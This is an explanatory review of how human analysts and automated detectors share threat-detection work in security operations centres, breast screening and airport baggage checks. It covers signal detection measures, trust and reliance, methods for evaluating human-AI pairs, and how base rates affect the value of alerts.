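# Analysts and AI detectors: trust, explanations and displayed uncertainty under time pressure

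## What the analyst and the detector each do

Detection work means finding rare threats among many harmless cases, such as an intrusion among computer alerts, a cancer among breast X-rays or a weapon among cabin bags. A person and a machine now often share this work. The machine, called the detector, scores or flags the cases, and the person, called the analyst, decides what each case is. Analysts sometimes follow a detector that is wrong and sometimes ignore one that is right. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, wrote about such failures long before machine learning became common, and most of the vocabulary comes from four papers published between 1983 and 2004.

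### Three settings

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems and investigates alerts. Its detectors are programs that read logs and network traffic and raise an alert when something resembles an attack, such as a burst of failed logins or a malicious file. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) describes three tiers of analyst. Tier 1 analysts triage alerts by checking whether each one is valid, judging how severe it is and escalating it if necessary. Tier 2 analysts respond to incidents by investigating them, connecting related events and working out who is behind them. Tier 3 analysts look for threats without waiting for an alert, do the forensic work and refine the detection rules.

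An alert can rest on very little evidence. Rastogi and colleagues give the example of a log line that records a failed password for a non-existent user, "admin", from the address 192.168.3.45. Addresses that begin with 192.168 belong to private networks, so the attempt probably came from inside the network. An analyst can't tell from this line alone whether an employee mistyped, a script has the wrong settings, or an intruder already in the network is guessing passwords.

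In screening mammography, a radiologist reads breast X-rays of women who have no symptoms and decides whether to recall each woman for more images and possibly a biopsy. The large majority of women screened do not have cancer. Overlapping normal tissue can look like a tumour, and dense tissue can hide one. A detector marks suspicious regions of the image, scores the whole examination, or does both.

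A baggage screener at an airport checkpoint examines X-ray images of cabin bags and either clears each bag or sends it for a further check. Two kinds of detector help the screener. Explosive detection systems raise an alarm for explosive material and for any object that prevents the equipment from detecting it, so an alarm may mean only that the equipment could not check part of the bag. Automated prohibited items detection software looks for other banned items. This software is new at checkpoints. The European Civil Aviation Conference's list, updated on 28 July 2026, contains products from two developers, with first notification dates in January and April of that year (ECAC, 2026).

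The first thing these jobs have in common is that their targets are rare. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2025) screened more than 904 million people at American airports in 2024 and found 7.4 firearms per million, about one for every 135,000 people. This rate excludes any guns that got through, and it is per person rather than per bag. Still, a screener could work for a very long time without encountering one.

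The costs of error are also lopsided. A missed intrusion, tumour or bomb can be a disaster, while a false alarm costs an investigation, an anxious wait for a recall appointment, or a few minutes at a search table. In all three jobs a "yes" is seldom the last word; it buys a closer look by someone else or by some other method. False alarms look cheap for that reason, and one by one they often are, but they arrive in quantity. Rastogi and colleagues cite an average of 3,832 alerts a day per SOC. At European checkpoints the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) set a limit on continuous viewing: when images arrive without a break, a screener should normally review them for no more than 20 minutes and then stop for at least 10. (The Commission has amended that regulation since, and the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) carried a further amendment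 in March, so an airport should work from the current text.)

The settings differ in whether anyone examines the cases that the detector does not flag. A radiologist who reads every mammogram does, but a Tier 1 analyst mostly does not, because an event that raises no alert never enters the queue. At checkpoints, it depends on the equipment. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires a screener to view every image from ordinary X-ray equipment. With explosive detection systems, it allows software to analyse the image instead, and the screener must then resolve the software's alarms. *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* (Bielby, 2026) reports the approval of one such product for "alarm-only" screening, in which people look only at the bags that trigger an alarm.

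### Four outcomes and two numbers

Each case is either a real threat or harmless, and the analyst or detector judging it either flags it or lets it pass. Flagging a real threat is a hit, and letting one pass is a miss. Flagging a harmless case is a false alarm, and letting one pass is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of real threats flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases flagged. Neither depends directly on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are real threats.

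Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such judgements, assumes that every case yields some amount of evidence. Threats yield more than harmless cases on average, but the amounts scatter around each average in a bell curve and the two curves overlap. The analyst or detector says "threat" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, the criterion. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. If both curves have the same spread, it follows from the two rates:

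d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

Suppose 10 bags in 1,000 hold a prohibited item, and a detector flags 8 of those 10 along with 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Its hit rate is 0.8, its false-alarm rate is 0.1, and d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. The airport then lowers the criterion until the same detector flags 9 of the 10. On the theory's assumptions, the false-alarm rate rises to 0.2 and d′ is still 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12, so the detector is no better than before. With the lower criterion, the airport finds one more prohibited item but searches 99 more harmless bags, and d′ does not measure whether that is worthwhile.

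*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) gives the criterion, c, as −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. It is zero when the cut-off lies midway between the two curves and positive when a "threat" response requires more evidence than that. In the example, c moves from 0.22 to −0.22. The distinction matters when someone claims that a change to the detector, the display or the training has "improved detection", because if hits and false alarms both rose, the change may have moved only the criterion.

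### Trust, compliance and reliance

An analyst also has a d′ and a criterion, and the detector is meant to influence the analyst's decisions. How much it does depends partly on trust. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour. In their account, beliefs about the automation shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the automation, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow.

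Circumstances often keep analysts from acting on their trust in a detector. They may have no time to consult it, or may find that consulting it takes more effort than it saves. The reverse also seems likely in a busy SOC, where an analyst with little faith in a detector may accept its verdicts because the queue is long. Lee and See list workload and self-confidence, alongside trust, as influences on what people do, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for a record of analysts' decisions.

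Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes two ways of acting on a detector, compliance and reliance. Compliance is doing what an alert calls for. Reliance, in Meyer's narrow sense, is taking no precautions as long as there is no alert. A radiologist complies by recalling a woman because the detector marked a region, and relies on the detector by looking more quickly at an image because it is unmarked.

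Wiczorek and colleagues turn both into shifts of the analyst's criterion:

compliance = c without a detector − c after an alert

reliance = c after silence − c without a detector

A value of zero means that the analyst is as ready to say "threat" as they would be with no detector. In Meyer's analysis, compliance ought to depend only on how often alerts turn out to be real, and reliance only on how often silence turns out to be safe. An analyst who is tired of false alarms therefore has a reason to comply less, but that alone is no reason to look harder at the cases the detector left unflagged.

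Most authors use "reliance" more broadly, to mean acting on either the detector's alarm or its silence, and the word has that sense here except where Meyer's two terms are being discussed. When nobody examines silent cases, as in alarm-only screening, the analyst doesn't choose whether to rely on silence, because the airport made that decision when it chose the workflow.

### Relying too much and too little

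Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the usual names for the two failures. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is some paper mill operators' rejection of automated controllers. In a single detection case, overreliance means following the detector when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right.

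| The detector's output | The case | If the analyst follows the detector | If the analyst overrules the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Threat | Hit | Miss (underreliance) |
| Alert | Harmless | False alarm (overreliance) | Correct rejection |
| Silence | Threat | Miss (overreliance) | Hit |
| Silence | Harmless | Correct rejection | False alarm (underreliance) |

These labels can be applied only in hindsight. If a detector is right 95 times in 100 and the analyst has no other evidence, following it every time is sensible, but five of those decisions will count as overreliance. Automation bias is narrower. It is the tendency to favour automated suggestions and neglect contrary evidence, so the term applies only where the analyst had such evidence or could easily have got it. The bias can lead to errors of commission, such as acting on a false alert, and errors of omission, such as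 missing a threat because no alert came.

Lee and See's remedy is calibrated trust, which matches what the automation can do. They call trust that exceeds this capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Trust should also have resolution, meaning that it changes noticeably with real differences in capability, and specificity, meaning that it attaches to particular functions rather than to the system as a whole. Suppose a baggage detector is excellent on handguns and mediocre on ceramic knives. A screener who gives it the same, average level of trust on both will trust it too little on guns and too much on knives.

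### Bainbridge's argument

Calibration depends on an analyst who can judge when the detector is wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives reasons to doubt that automation leaves operators able to make such judgments. The paper is about industrial process control, with examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks, which usually includes watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over is the hardest part of the job and requires more skill than average, because something is already abnormal by then. But skill fades without use, and knowledge of the process develops only through practice with feedback. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would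 not have.

Watching is no easier, she wrote, citing earlier studies of vigilance, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. The operator also has no clear basis for checking the computer's decisions if engineers installed it because it decides better than the operator. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

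Bainbridge's point that an operator needs time to build up a picture of the process applies far better to a SOC incident than to a checkpoint, where the screener has no running plant to stabilise and one bag has little to do with the next. Her point about leftover tasks applies to all detection work. A detector that clears the easy cases leaves the analyst with the ambiguous ones and with fewer ordinary cases to practise on, though whether skill declines measurably as a result is an empirical question. The logical difficulty she raised, of asking a person to check a machine that decides better, has a partial answer here, because the analyst often knows things that are not in the detector's input. For example, a radiologist may have a letter about earlier surgery, and a Tier 1 analyst can telephone the owner of the account. Without some such advantage, it is hard to see what an analyst's veto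 over a better detector would add.

### The decisions, in order

Whoever sets up a pairing has a series of choices to make. The order matters, because each choice narrows the ones after it.

1. Define what counts as a threat and what happens after a "yes". Until it is clear whether an escalation takes Tier 2 ten minutes or a day, nobody can weigh a false alarm against a miss.
2. Estimate the base rate in the stream of cases that the pair will actually handle, and measure the detector and the analysts on such cases, separately and together.
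3. Decide which cases a person will examine: all of them, the flagged ones only, or the flagged ones plus a sample of the silent ones.
4. Set the detector's criterion in the light of the costs and the base rate. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to alarms that go off falsely, often because whoever set the trade-off between false alarms and misses had not considered the base rate.
5. Choose what the analyst sees (a bare flag, a probability, reasons, a written verdict) and whether it appears before or after the analyst's own look at the case.
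6. Fix the time available per case, and settle in advance what gives way when the queue outgrows the staff.
7. Say who may overrule the detector, in which direction, and what evidence that takes.
8. Arrange for analysts to learn how their cases turned out and to keep in practice, and put someone in charge of checking the pair once it is in service.

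## Measuring the analyst, the detector and the pair

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to pick out fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 55% of the time, the detector alone 73%, and people who saw the detector's prediction 69%. People were therefore 14 percentage points more accurate with the detector than without it, but still 4 points less accurate than the detector alone. An evaluation has to measure the analyst alone, the detector alone and the pair to show both results.

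Vaccaro and colleagues call it augmentation when the pair outperforms the person alone, and synergy when the pair outperforms both the person alone and the detector alone. Where the law or safety concerns rule out full automation, augmentation may be the only question that matters in practice. Elsewhere the detector could be used alone, probably more cheaply, so the pair needs to show synergy or some benefit that the score doesn't measure. The detector's own score is useful even where a person must decide, because it shows how much performance the current way of working loses.

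### Obtaining the three figures

Measurement starts with a set of cases whose true status has been established independently. The set has to include cases the detector does not flag, because otherwise the detector's misses can't be counted. Running the detector on the set, at the criterion it will use in service, gives the first baseline. For all three baselines, hits and false alarms are better measures than accuracy, since a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate when 1% of cases are threats. The set also needs enough real threats, because with only 20, a measured hit rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way.

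The analysts are harder to measure because they have to judge the cases both with and without the detector, and they may remember cases they have already seen. There are two common ways to deal with this.

In a crossover design, the experimenter splits the cases into two sets of equal difficulty. Half the analysts judge set A without the detector and set B with it, and the other half do the reverse. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, used this design with 80 pairs of photographs, asking people whether each pair showed one person or two. Across the group, every pair received both aided and unaided judgements, and nobody saw the same pair twice.

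In a sequential design, the analyst judges a case, sees the detector's output, and then judges the same case again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, and 20 of them used a sequential procedure. This procedure shows which decisions the detector changed. It also makes the analyst commit to an answer first, which many workflows do not, and that commitment may affect how readily the analyst defers to the detector. An organisation whose analysts will see the alert first should probably take its overall figures from a crossover design and use a sequential test on a smaller sample to find where the pair goes wrong.

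### Rules for combining two judgements

How good a pair's score is depends on what the two members could have achieved together. Suppose an analyst has a d′ of 1.5 and a detector is right 93% of the time on both threats and harmless cases, for a d′ of about 2.95. Half the cases are threats, missed threats and false alarms are equally serious, and neither member is biased towards either answer. The analyst alone is then right 77% of the time.

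The best possible result comes from optimal weighting. Both members state how strong their evidence is, and the pair averages the two amounts, giving more weight to the member with the higher d′. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the result:

d′pair = √(d′analyst² + d′detector²)

For the example, this is √(2.25 + 8.70), or about 3.3. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compares this rule with several less efficient ones. The table applies some of them to the same pair.

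| Rule | How the pair decides | d′ | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both members' evidence, weighted by d′ | 3.3 | 95% |
| Contingent criterion, ideal shift | Analyst lowers the criterion after an alert and raises it after silence | 3.0 | 93.5% |
| Better member decides | Always follows the detector | 2.95 | 93% |
| Probability matching | In a disagreement, follows the detector 93% of the time | 2.8 | 92% |
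| Contingent criterion, half the ideal shift | Analyst moves the criterion the right way, but too little | 2.7 | 91% |
| Coin flip | In a disagreement, follows the detector half the time | 2.1 | 85% |

When the analyst and detector agree, their shared answer stands, and when they disagree, the coin flip gives each answer an equal chance. The pair's hit rate is therefore the average of their individual hit rates, (77% + 93%) / 2 = 85%. Its false-alarm rate is likewise (23% + 7%) / 2 = 15%. The pair's hit rate is higher than the analyst's 77% but well below the 93% the detector would achieve alone.

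The contingent-criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985, suits a detector that gives only an alert or silence. The analyst looks at the case after the detector has spoken and judges it by one of two criteria. An online supplement, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, gives the steps for finding the ideal ones when both errors cost the same:

β = (1 − p) / p

c = ln β / d′analyst

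Here p is the chance that the case is a threat, given the detector's output, and c is the criterion as before. "Threat" is the better answer when the analyst's evidence is more than β times as likely if the case is a threat as if it is harmless. After an alert in the example, p is 0.93, so β is 0.075 and c is −1.72. When the detector is silent, c is +1.72. An analyst who followed these criteria would overrule about one in six false alerts and fewer than one in a hundred true alerts.

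Few people will be that restrained, and even the ideal analyst raises the pair only from 93% to 93.5%. When the designer also tunes the detector's criterion to suit the pair, Meyer and Kuchar approximate the pair's best d′ as √(d′analyst² + d′detector² − 0.3 × d′analyst × d′detector), which gives 3.1 here. Their calculations show that pairing helps most when the two members are about equally good. If each has a d′ of 1, a perfect pair reaches 1.3, but if the detector's d′ is 2 and the person's is 1, the pair reaches only 2.06.

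When threats are rare, p after an alert can be far below 0.93 even for a good detector, and both criteria rise. The ideal gap between them, measured in ln β, stays the same because it depends only on the detector's hit and false-alarm rates. A screener may therefore be right to be sceptical of alerts when most bags are harmless. The important measure is how differently the screener treats flagged and unflagged bags.

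Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use the same mathematics to calculate how much a perfectly rational user would contribute. Their measure is the share of the uncertainty about the final decision that remains once the detector's output is known. It is 1 when the output has no bearing on the decision and 0 when the output determines it. In their worked case, the share falls below 20% once the detector's d′ is more than double the person's. An analyst in that position who often overrules the detector is probably doing harm, but one who hardly ever does so has very little influence on the outcome, even if the job description includes oversight.

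A security manager might prefer a simpler rule and investigate whenever either the analyst or the detector flags a threat. In the example, this rule catches 98% of threats but flags 28% of harmless cases, for a d′ of 2.7. The detector alone would flag only 21% of harmless cases if its criterion were lowered to catch the same 98% of threats.

These figures assume that the analyst's evidence and the detector's are independent once the true status of the case is fixed. Meyer and Kuchar warn that in practice the two often overlap, which lowers the best d′ the pair can achieve. Under the standard formula for correlated evidence, a correlation of about 0.5 in the example brings that d′ back to 2.95, at which point the analyst adds nothing. A screener looking at the same X-ray image as the detector may well be close to that point, but a Tier 1 analyst who phones the owner of an account is not, because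 the call provides separate evidence.

### How people performed against these rules

Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments at Flinders University in South Australia, with 40, 37 and 36 adults recruited there, to see which rule people's performance resembled. Participants judged whether an image of random blue and orange dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, when the true mix was 52 to 48. The detector was simulated, with a d′ of 3, and its evidence was independent of what the participant saw. Participants knew that it was right 93% of the time. Each did 100 scored trials alone and 100 with the detector, and learned after every trial whether the answer was correct. The detector showed a strength rating beside its verdict in the first and third experiments and only a verdict in the second, but the rating made no credible difference to how much the detector helped. The third experiment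 added points for right answers and deductions for wrong ones.

With the detector's help, the hit rate in the first experiment rose from 82% to 90% and the false-alarm rate fell from 14% to 10%. Across all three experiments, d′ rose by 0.54. But the pairs' d′ was still 1.00 below the prediction for optimal weighting, 0.69 below that for the ideal contingent criterion and 0.29 below that for leaving the decision to the better member. It was 0.27 above the coin-flip prediction. The prediction from probability matching was the closest, at only 0.11 too high.

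That match doesn't mean people were deferring to the detector 93% of the time. Bartlett and McCarley found that participants' criteria after each kind of verdict were much less extreme than probability matching would produce. The criterion averaged −0.54 after one verdict and 0.60 after the other, where the ideal values were −1.19 and 1.19. People moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have.

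A second account, in which each participant settled disagreements by deferring at a fixed personal rate, fitted the data equally well. It required those rates to be spread evenly from never to always. Bartlett and McCarley thought it implausible that people would be so inconsistent with one another, and preferred the contingent criterion with too small a shift. Analysts who shift their criterion overrule the detector mostly when their own evidence is strong, whereas analysts who defer at a fixed rate overrule it just as often when they are guessing. Recording analysts' confidence before they see the detector's output would help to show which is happening in a given team.

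The conditions in these experiments were very different from those in a SOC. The images were split evenly between two categories, both types of error carried the same penalty, and participants were under no time pressure. But participants knew the detector's accuracy and had constant feedback, so a lack of either can't explain the results. The points also made little difference.

Later work varied the detector and the task. Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, set the detector's reliability at 60%, 85% or 96%. The two better detectors improved discrimination, but the 60% one did not. People still came closest to the best performance possible with the 60% detector, because they gave it little weight, which was about what it deserved. They gave the better detectors far too little weight. A manager who replaces a mediocre detector with an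 excellent one can therefore expect only part of the improvement to show in the pair's results.

*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022) applied the method to a task closer to real work. Participants looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images of bags, with and without a 93% reliable detector that gave its verdict in text. Three experiments varied when the verdict appeared, participants' certainty about the target and how common targets were. Performance was similar in all three and came closest to the coin flip, well below the level in the dot task. The study does not establish why, but searching a cluttered bag takes more effort than judging an overall colour, and a person who has searched and found nothing may be reluctant to accept that something is there.

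Results for face matching are similar. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, re-analysed five earlier experiments against these rules and found performance closest to the least efficient ones. In their crossover experiment, Carragher and colleagues tested 160 members of the public, recruited online in the United States. The simulated detector gave answers from a real face recognition network, with a few extra errors added to bring its accuracy to 95%. Participants averaged 82.2% alone and 91.3% with the detector. The three who made no mistakes alone scored 92.5%, 95% and 97.5% with the detector, on a different set of faces.

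Participants seem to have partly expected this. Although they knew the detector was 95% accurate, 127 of the 160 predicted that they would score below 95% when using it. The test left little room to improve on the detector, which made only two errors in the 40 pairs that each person judged with its help. To beat it, a participant had to catch at least one of those errors while overturning almost none of its correct answers.

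### Finding where the pair loses

A pair that scores below its detector has either rejected good advice or accepted bad advice too often, and the overall score doesn't distinguish the two. Schemmer and colleagues defined two ratios in 2023 that do, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions. Both ratios start from the analyst's first answer, so they require a sequential test.

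Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the analyst switched to the right answer, out of those where the analyst was wrong at first and the detector was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the analyst kept the right answer, out of those where the analyst was right at first and the detector was wrong. Both would ideally be 1, according to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025). A shortfall in relative AI reliance is underreliance, and a shortfall in relative self-reliance is overreliance.

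Take 100 cases in which each answer is either "threat" or "harmless":

| Who was right at first | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 67 | 67 |
| Only the detector | 18 | 12 |
| Only the analyst | 8 | 5 |
| Neither | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 84 |

The analyst alone would have got 75 cases right and the detector alone 85. The pair could have got 93 right if the analyst had chosen the correct answer every time the two disagreed. The analyst switched to the detector's answer in 12 of the 18 cases where only the detector was right, a relative AI reliance of 0.67, and kept their own answer in 5 of the 8 cases where only they were right, a relative self-reliance of 0.63. The pair therefore got 84 right, nine more than the analyst alone and one fewer than the detector alone.

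Suppose a colleague switches in 15 of the 18 and holds firm in only 2 of the 8. The total is again 84, but the ratios are 0.83 and 0.25. The first analyst mostly needs to accept more good advice, and the colleague needs to resist more bad advice, so the same retraining would not suit both. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines an agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the system's, which is 89% for the first analyst and 95% for the colleague. This measure would be a misleading guide because it does not distinguish agreeing with the detector when it is right from agreeing when it is wrong.

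The sum of the two ratios is a rough check on judgement. Someone who settles every disagreement by a coin flip scores about 0.5 on each, and someone who always defers scores 1 and 0. The sum is 1 in both cases, as it is for anyone who defers at a fixed rate. It exceeds 1 only if the analyst has some ability to tell good advice from bad. The first analyst's sum is 1.29 and the colleague's is 1.08.

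Good judgement of this kind may still not be enough to beat the detector. The analyst has to keep a correct answer against wrong advice more often than they keep a wrong answer against correct advice. Here the detector's advice is wrong in 8 of these cases and correct in 18. If the analyst keeps the correct answer in 5 of the 8, they have to switch correctly in at least 14 of the 18 to beat the detector. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes a definition that counts reliance as appropriate only when the two ratios together let the pair outperform each member alone. This is stricter than asking whether people can tell good advice from bad, and it depends partly on how often each member is right when the other is wrong, which the analyst can't control.

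Any report should include both ratios, because a change to the display can raise one and lower the other. Reporting only the ratio that rose would make the change look like a success. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation at all.

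In detection work, it is better to calculate the two ratios separately for threats and harmless cases, even though the figures for threats will be based on few cases. The ratios count all disagreements equally, and when threats are rare, nearly all disagreements are about harmless cases. An analyst could therefore score well on both ratios while accepting the detector's answer every time it misses a real threat.

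### Which member was stronger

Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 shows how often pairs succeed across many tasks. Every experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and online workers, and the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

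The comparisons are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Pairs did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of their two members by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). On tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, which include detection, they did worse than the better member by 0.27. Tests showed signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, so the 0.64 may be too high, but showed none in the comparison with the better member.

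The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The pair beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In the fake-review experiment, the AI was better and the pair did worse than the AI alone. The same researchers ran the same design on pictures of birds, with an equally accurate AI. People alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

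Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own opinion. That is plausible, but giving the detector too little weight could produce the same pattern. In Meyer and Kuchar's analysis, a person who does this drifts back towards their own unaided performance. If the person is stronger than the detector, the pair only misses a possible gain. If the detector is stronger, the pair does worse than the detector alone. A uniform habit of giving good detectors too little weight, such as Bartlett and McCarley observed, would therefore produce gains when the person is stronger and losses when the detector is, even if everyone had the same insight into their own errors. Average scores can't separate these explanations, but measuring relative AI reliance and self-reliance in both kinds of pair could.

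The averages are a poor guide to how any particular pairing will perform, because results varied between experiments far more than chance would explain. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to the average, and neither did the type of participant. Most of the experiments measured overall accuracy, but Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a less accurate pair could still be worth having if the person prevents a few rare, very serious errors. That is a reasonable defence of many radiologists and screeners, but testing it requires measuring the hit rate on particular kinds of threat.

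### Why a trust questionnaire is no substitute

Asking analysts how much they trust the detector takes much less work than any of this, but Raees and Papangelis conclude from recent studies that such ratings do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Of the 22 studies, 20 used novices, but the reasons for this conclusion apply to professionals too.

Ratings of trust and reliance predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on the AI accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice. Agreement is also easier to predict than appropriate reliance, because it includes agreeing with mistakes. Volunteers in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* said they distrusted human identification more than computer identification, but a label reading "same"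 or "different" shifted their certainty about a pair of faces equally whether it came from a person or a computer. The labels did not change their ability to tell faces apart, which is consistent with a shift in their criterion for judging two faces to be the same.

A higher trust rating is also not always better. In Carragher and colleagues' experiment, 130 participants said beforehand that they trusted the detector and 30 said they did not. The median improvement was 10 percentage points among those who trusted it and 6.25 among those who did not, and both groups still performed worse than the detector. More trust went with larger improvements there because the detector was much better than most of the participants. If a detector were weaker than its analysts, the same high ratings could accompany a decline in performance. Participants' confidence in their own ability did not help identify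 who should defer to the detector either, since it had no significant correlation with how well they matched faces.

A questionnaire's deeper limitation is that it yields one number per person, while overreliance and underreliance happen case by case. The analyst who switched in 12 of 18 cases and the colleague who switched in 15 could both circle "7 out of 10", and the form would not show which of them had accepted more of the detector's mistakes.

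## Choosing which cases reach an analyst

Most of the calculations so far assumed that half the cases were threats. In detection work the share of threats, or base rate, is usually far smaller. The probability that a flagged case is a threat, called the alert's predictive value, depends heavily on the base rate, so an analyst can't work it out from the hit and false-alarm rates alone.

### What an alert is worth

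Suppose a detector with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate screens 10,000 events. If 1% of the events are threats, it flags 95 of the 100 threats and 495 of the 9,900 harmless events. If 0.1% are threats, it flags an average of 9.5 of the 10 threats and about 500 of the 9,990 harmless events.

| Base rate | Alerts | Real alerts | Predictive value | Threats among the silent events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
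| 1% | 590 | 95 | 16% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 0.1% | 509 | 9.5 | 1.9% | 1 in 19,000 |

The two queues are nearly the same length because harmless events fill both. The detector is equally good in both cases, with a d′ of 3.29.

This calculation is quickest to repeat for another detector using odds. The odds that an alert is real are the odds before the alert multiplied by the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate, which here is 95/5, or 19. At a 1% base rate, the odds rise from 1:99 to 19:99, a probability of 16%.

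When threats are rare, a better hit rate barely raises predictive value. At a base rate of 0.1%, raising the hit rate from 95% to 100% would increase predictive value only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would instead increase it to 16%. Figures from a balanced test can also mislead a buyer. If half the test cases were threats, 95% of this detector's alerts would be real, even though 98% would be false at the 0.1% base rate.

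### When an alert is worth checking

Suppose that a check costs C, and that checking a real threat averts a loss L, measured in the same unit. If the alert has a probability p of being real, the check costs C for certain and averts L with probability p. Checking therefore pays when pL is greater than C, or

p > C / L

The same rule follows from the general formula for the best criterion, which Meyer and Kuchar give as

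β* = [(1 − P) / P] × U

P is the base rate, and U is the extra cost of a false alarm over a correct rejection, divided by the extra cost of a miss over a hit. If every check costs C, whatever the result, and a missed real case costs L, then a false alarm costs C more than a correct rejection, and a miss costs L − C more than a hit. U is therefore C / (L − C). An alert is worth checking when its odds of being real exceed U, or equivalently when its probability of being real, p, exceeds C / L.

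If averting a threat is worth 20 checks, an alert is worth checking when the chance that it is real exceeds 5%. At the 1% base rate, 590 checks avert losses worth 1,900 checks, about three times the effort. At 0.1%, 509 checks avert losses worth only 190. Ignoring every alert in that queue would be sensible, so unopened alerts would not be evidence that an analyst was lazy or distrusted the detector. For this detector, checking alerts breaks even at a base rate of about 0.28%, or one threat in 360 events.

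L is hard to estimate, and its value can change the answer: the 0.1% queue becomes worth checking once L exceeds the cost of about 54 checks. L includes only the damage that a check at this stage would prevent, so it is smaller if a later control would have stopped the intruder anyway. The rule also assumes spare capacity. When there are more alerts than staff can check, opening one means leaving another closed, so it makes sense to rank alerts by the expected loss averted per minute of checking.

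If a detector's alerts aren't worth checking, an organisation can raise the detector's criterion instead of abandoning the queue. On the usual bell-curve assumptions, moving this detector to a false-alarm rate of 0.5% lowers its hit rate to 76%. At the 0.1% base rate it then raises 58 alerts, 13% of them real, and checking them averts losses equivalent to about 152 checks. By Meyer and Kuchar's formula, the best criterion is higher still, giving a hit rate of about 67% and 29 alerts, nearly a quarter of them real. Many security managers would refuse to let a third of threats through. They may be right, but their refusal implies that they consider a miss worse than 20 checks, and they should redo the calculation with the higher figure.

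### Crying wolf

The "cry wolf" effect is a loss of response to a detector that has raised too many false alarms. The term covers the reasonable neglect just described, in which people answer few alerts because few are real. It also covers distrust that is greater than the predictive value warrants, or that spreads to more reliable alerts and detectors.

Reluctance to use a detector is a failure of judgement only when it exceeds what the detector's errors justify, and showing that excess takes a controlled comparison. A researcher can give two groups detectors that make the same number of errors, mostly false alarms for the first group and mostly misses for the second. If false alarms reduce people's willingness to use a detector more than misses do, the first group should perform worse.

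Earlier experiments had suggested that an aid's false alarms harm performance more than its misses do. Bartlett (2018) tested this idea in a simulated baggage-screening task for *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a doctoral thesis at Flinders University. Participants worked either alone or with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Bartlett independently varied how readily the aid and the participants reported a threat, because people might simply prefer an aid whose bias matches their own. She found no evidence that false alarms did more harm than misses, and concluded that the effect may be less robust than the earlier work suggested.

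This is a reason to doubt that false alarms are always the worse error, but it doesn't establish which error is worse in a SOC. Unless targets are very rare, people using an aid that is right 95% of the time see few false alarms, so they have less reason to grow tired of them than an analyst whose alerts are false 49 times in 50.

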